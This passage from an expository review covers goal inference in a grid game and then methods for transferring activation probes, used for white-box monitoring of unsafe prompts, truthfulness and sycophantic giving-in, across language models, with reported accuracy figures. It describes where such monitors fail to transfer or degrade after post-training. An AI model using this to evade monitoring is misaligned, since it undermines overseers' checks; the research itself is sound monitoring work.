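The researchers therefore trained a network to do the reasoning on a five-by-five grid. It estimates the goal from the message, and the starting square from the message and the actions. It then simulates how an optimal listener would move, and training adjusts the estimates until the simulated moves match the recorded ones. The network identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, missed another 12 by one step, and missed the last by two.

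The errors come from the learning method, not from a lack of information. If the goal is in the middle column, a listener that starts at the left edge moves right twice, which rules out the first two columns, and one that starts at the right edge moves left twice, which rules out the last two. The same argument works for every column and row, so an exact search with enough episodes would find every goal.

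The conditions were also favourable, because the recorded listener followed the same trained policy that the decoder used in its simulations, and the researchers had assigned one message to each goal themselves. Exact elimination would be fragile with less capable agents, because one unnecessary step to the right can permanently rule out the true goal.

### Reading language models the observer has never seen

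Since 2025, several teams have tested a related kind of observer, called a probe, on language models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and predicts a property such as whether a prompt is unsafe. The model is an actor only in a loose sense, because it isn't trying to communicate this property, but applying a probe trained on one model to another is a similar problem.

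A probe that reads one model's raw activations doesn't work directly on another model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, point out that models differ in size, and that even two models with activations of the same length may store the same information in different directions.

Their remedy is to describe each text by its relation to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. If g(x) is a model's activation for text x, coordinate i of the new description is the angle between g(x) and the activation for anchor aᵢ:

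$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}$$

Rotating all activations changes their raw values but not the angles between them, so a probe that uses angles can work on models that differ by a rotation. The probe also gets one number per anchor from every model, whatever the model's size.

Nobody has to label the anchors for the new model, but the observer chooses them and knows which text produced each activation. This is far more access than a camera provides. In a referential game, an observer with that access could give the actor every intent in turn and record the whole code.

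Bakker and Louizos measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the margin above 50% that probes reached on their own model. The results varied a lot between tasks. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, probes that predicted the correct answer to a two-choice question scored 95.9% on unfamiliar models, compared with 96.2% on their own. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they scored 72.5% on unfamiliar models, compared with 89.1% on their own, keeping only 58% of the margin.

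Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used a rotation instead of angles. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models and looked for the rotation R that best turns the old model's activations aᵢ into the new model's activations bᵢ, after centring both:

$$\min_{R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{600}\lVert R\,a_i-b_i\rVert^2$$

They tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. On their four main tasks, probes moved in this way beat those of Bakker and Louizos by 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares transferred probes with probes trained on the new model. A mean-shift probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and a logistic probe has weights trained to separate the classes as well as possible.

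| What the probe predicts | Probe | Trained on the new model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt is unsafe (XSTest) | Mean-shift | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Whether a statement is true (TruthfulQA) | Mean-shift | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will give in to the user's opinion | Mean-shift | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Whether the model will give in to the user's opinion | Logistic | 0.82 | 0.62 |

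The simpler probe transferred better because the logistic one relied more on directions that were useful in one model but had no close counterpart in the other. More flexible maps between the models fitted the 600 sentences better than the rotation did, but the probes transferred less well through them. This remained true with 20,000 sentences. Marincat had found the same order when translating messages between chains of small models.

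Transfer worked best for properties of the text, which are the same whichever model reads it. Models differ, however, in which questions they give in to the user on. On prompts that pushed against the model's own answer, this difference between models explained nearly all of the mean-shift probe's loss. Across all prompts, about two thirds of the loss arose because the rotation did not give the right direction in the new model.

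The rotation helped about as much as a small number of labelled examples from the new model: at most 4 for unsafe prompts, 21 for true statements and 57 for a set of maths problems. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend transfer mainly when the original training texts are no longer available, and retraining otherwise. Averaging the probes from several model families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on three tasks, and most of the benefit came from adding the second family.

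Models of the same family can differ too. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports moving a probe for positive or negative sentiment from the smallest model in Pythia, a series of small language models, to one about six times as large. After the researchers aligned the two models with 2,000 unlabelled examples, the probe scored 0.875, against 0.885 for a probe trained on the larger model. According to *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved between two Pythia models worked reasonably well on most datasets but failed on those about programming code and human languages until the researchers retrained them.

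Further training of a model can also make a probe less accurate. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes from the earlier version still worked on the later one while it was reading a text, but they did worse at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The drop grew towards the upper layers. Anchors may help, since Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes withstood model updates better than ordinary ones.
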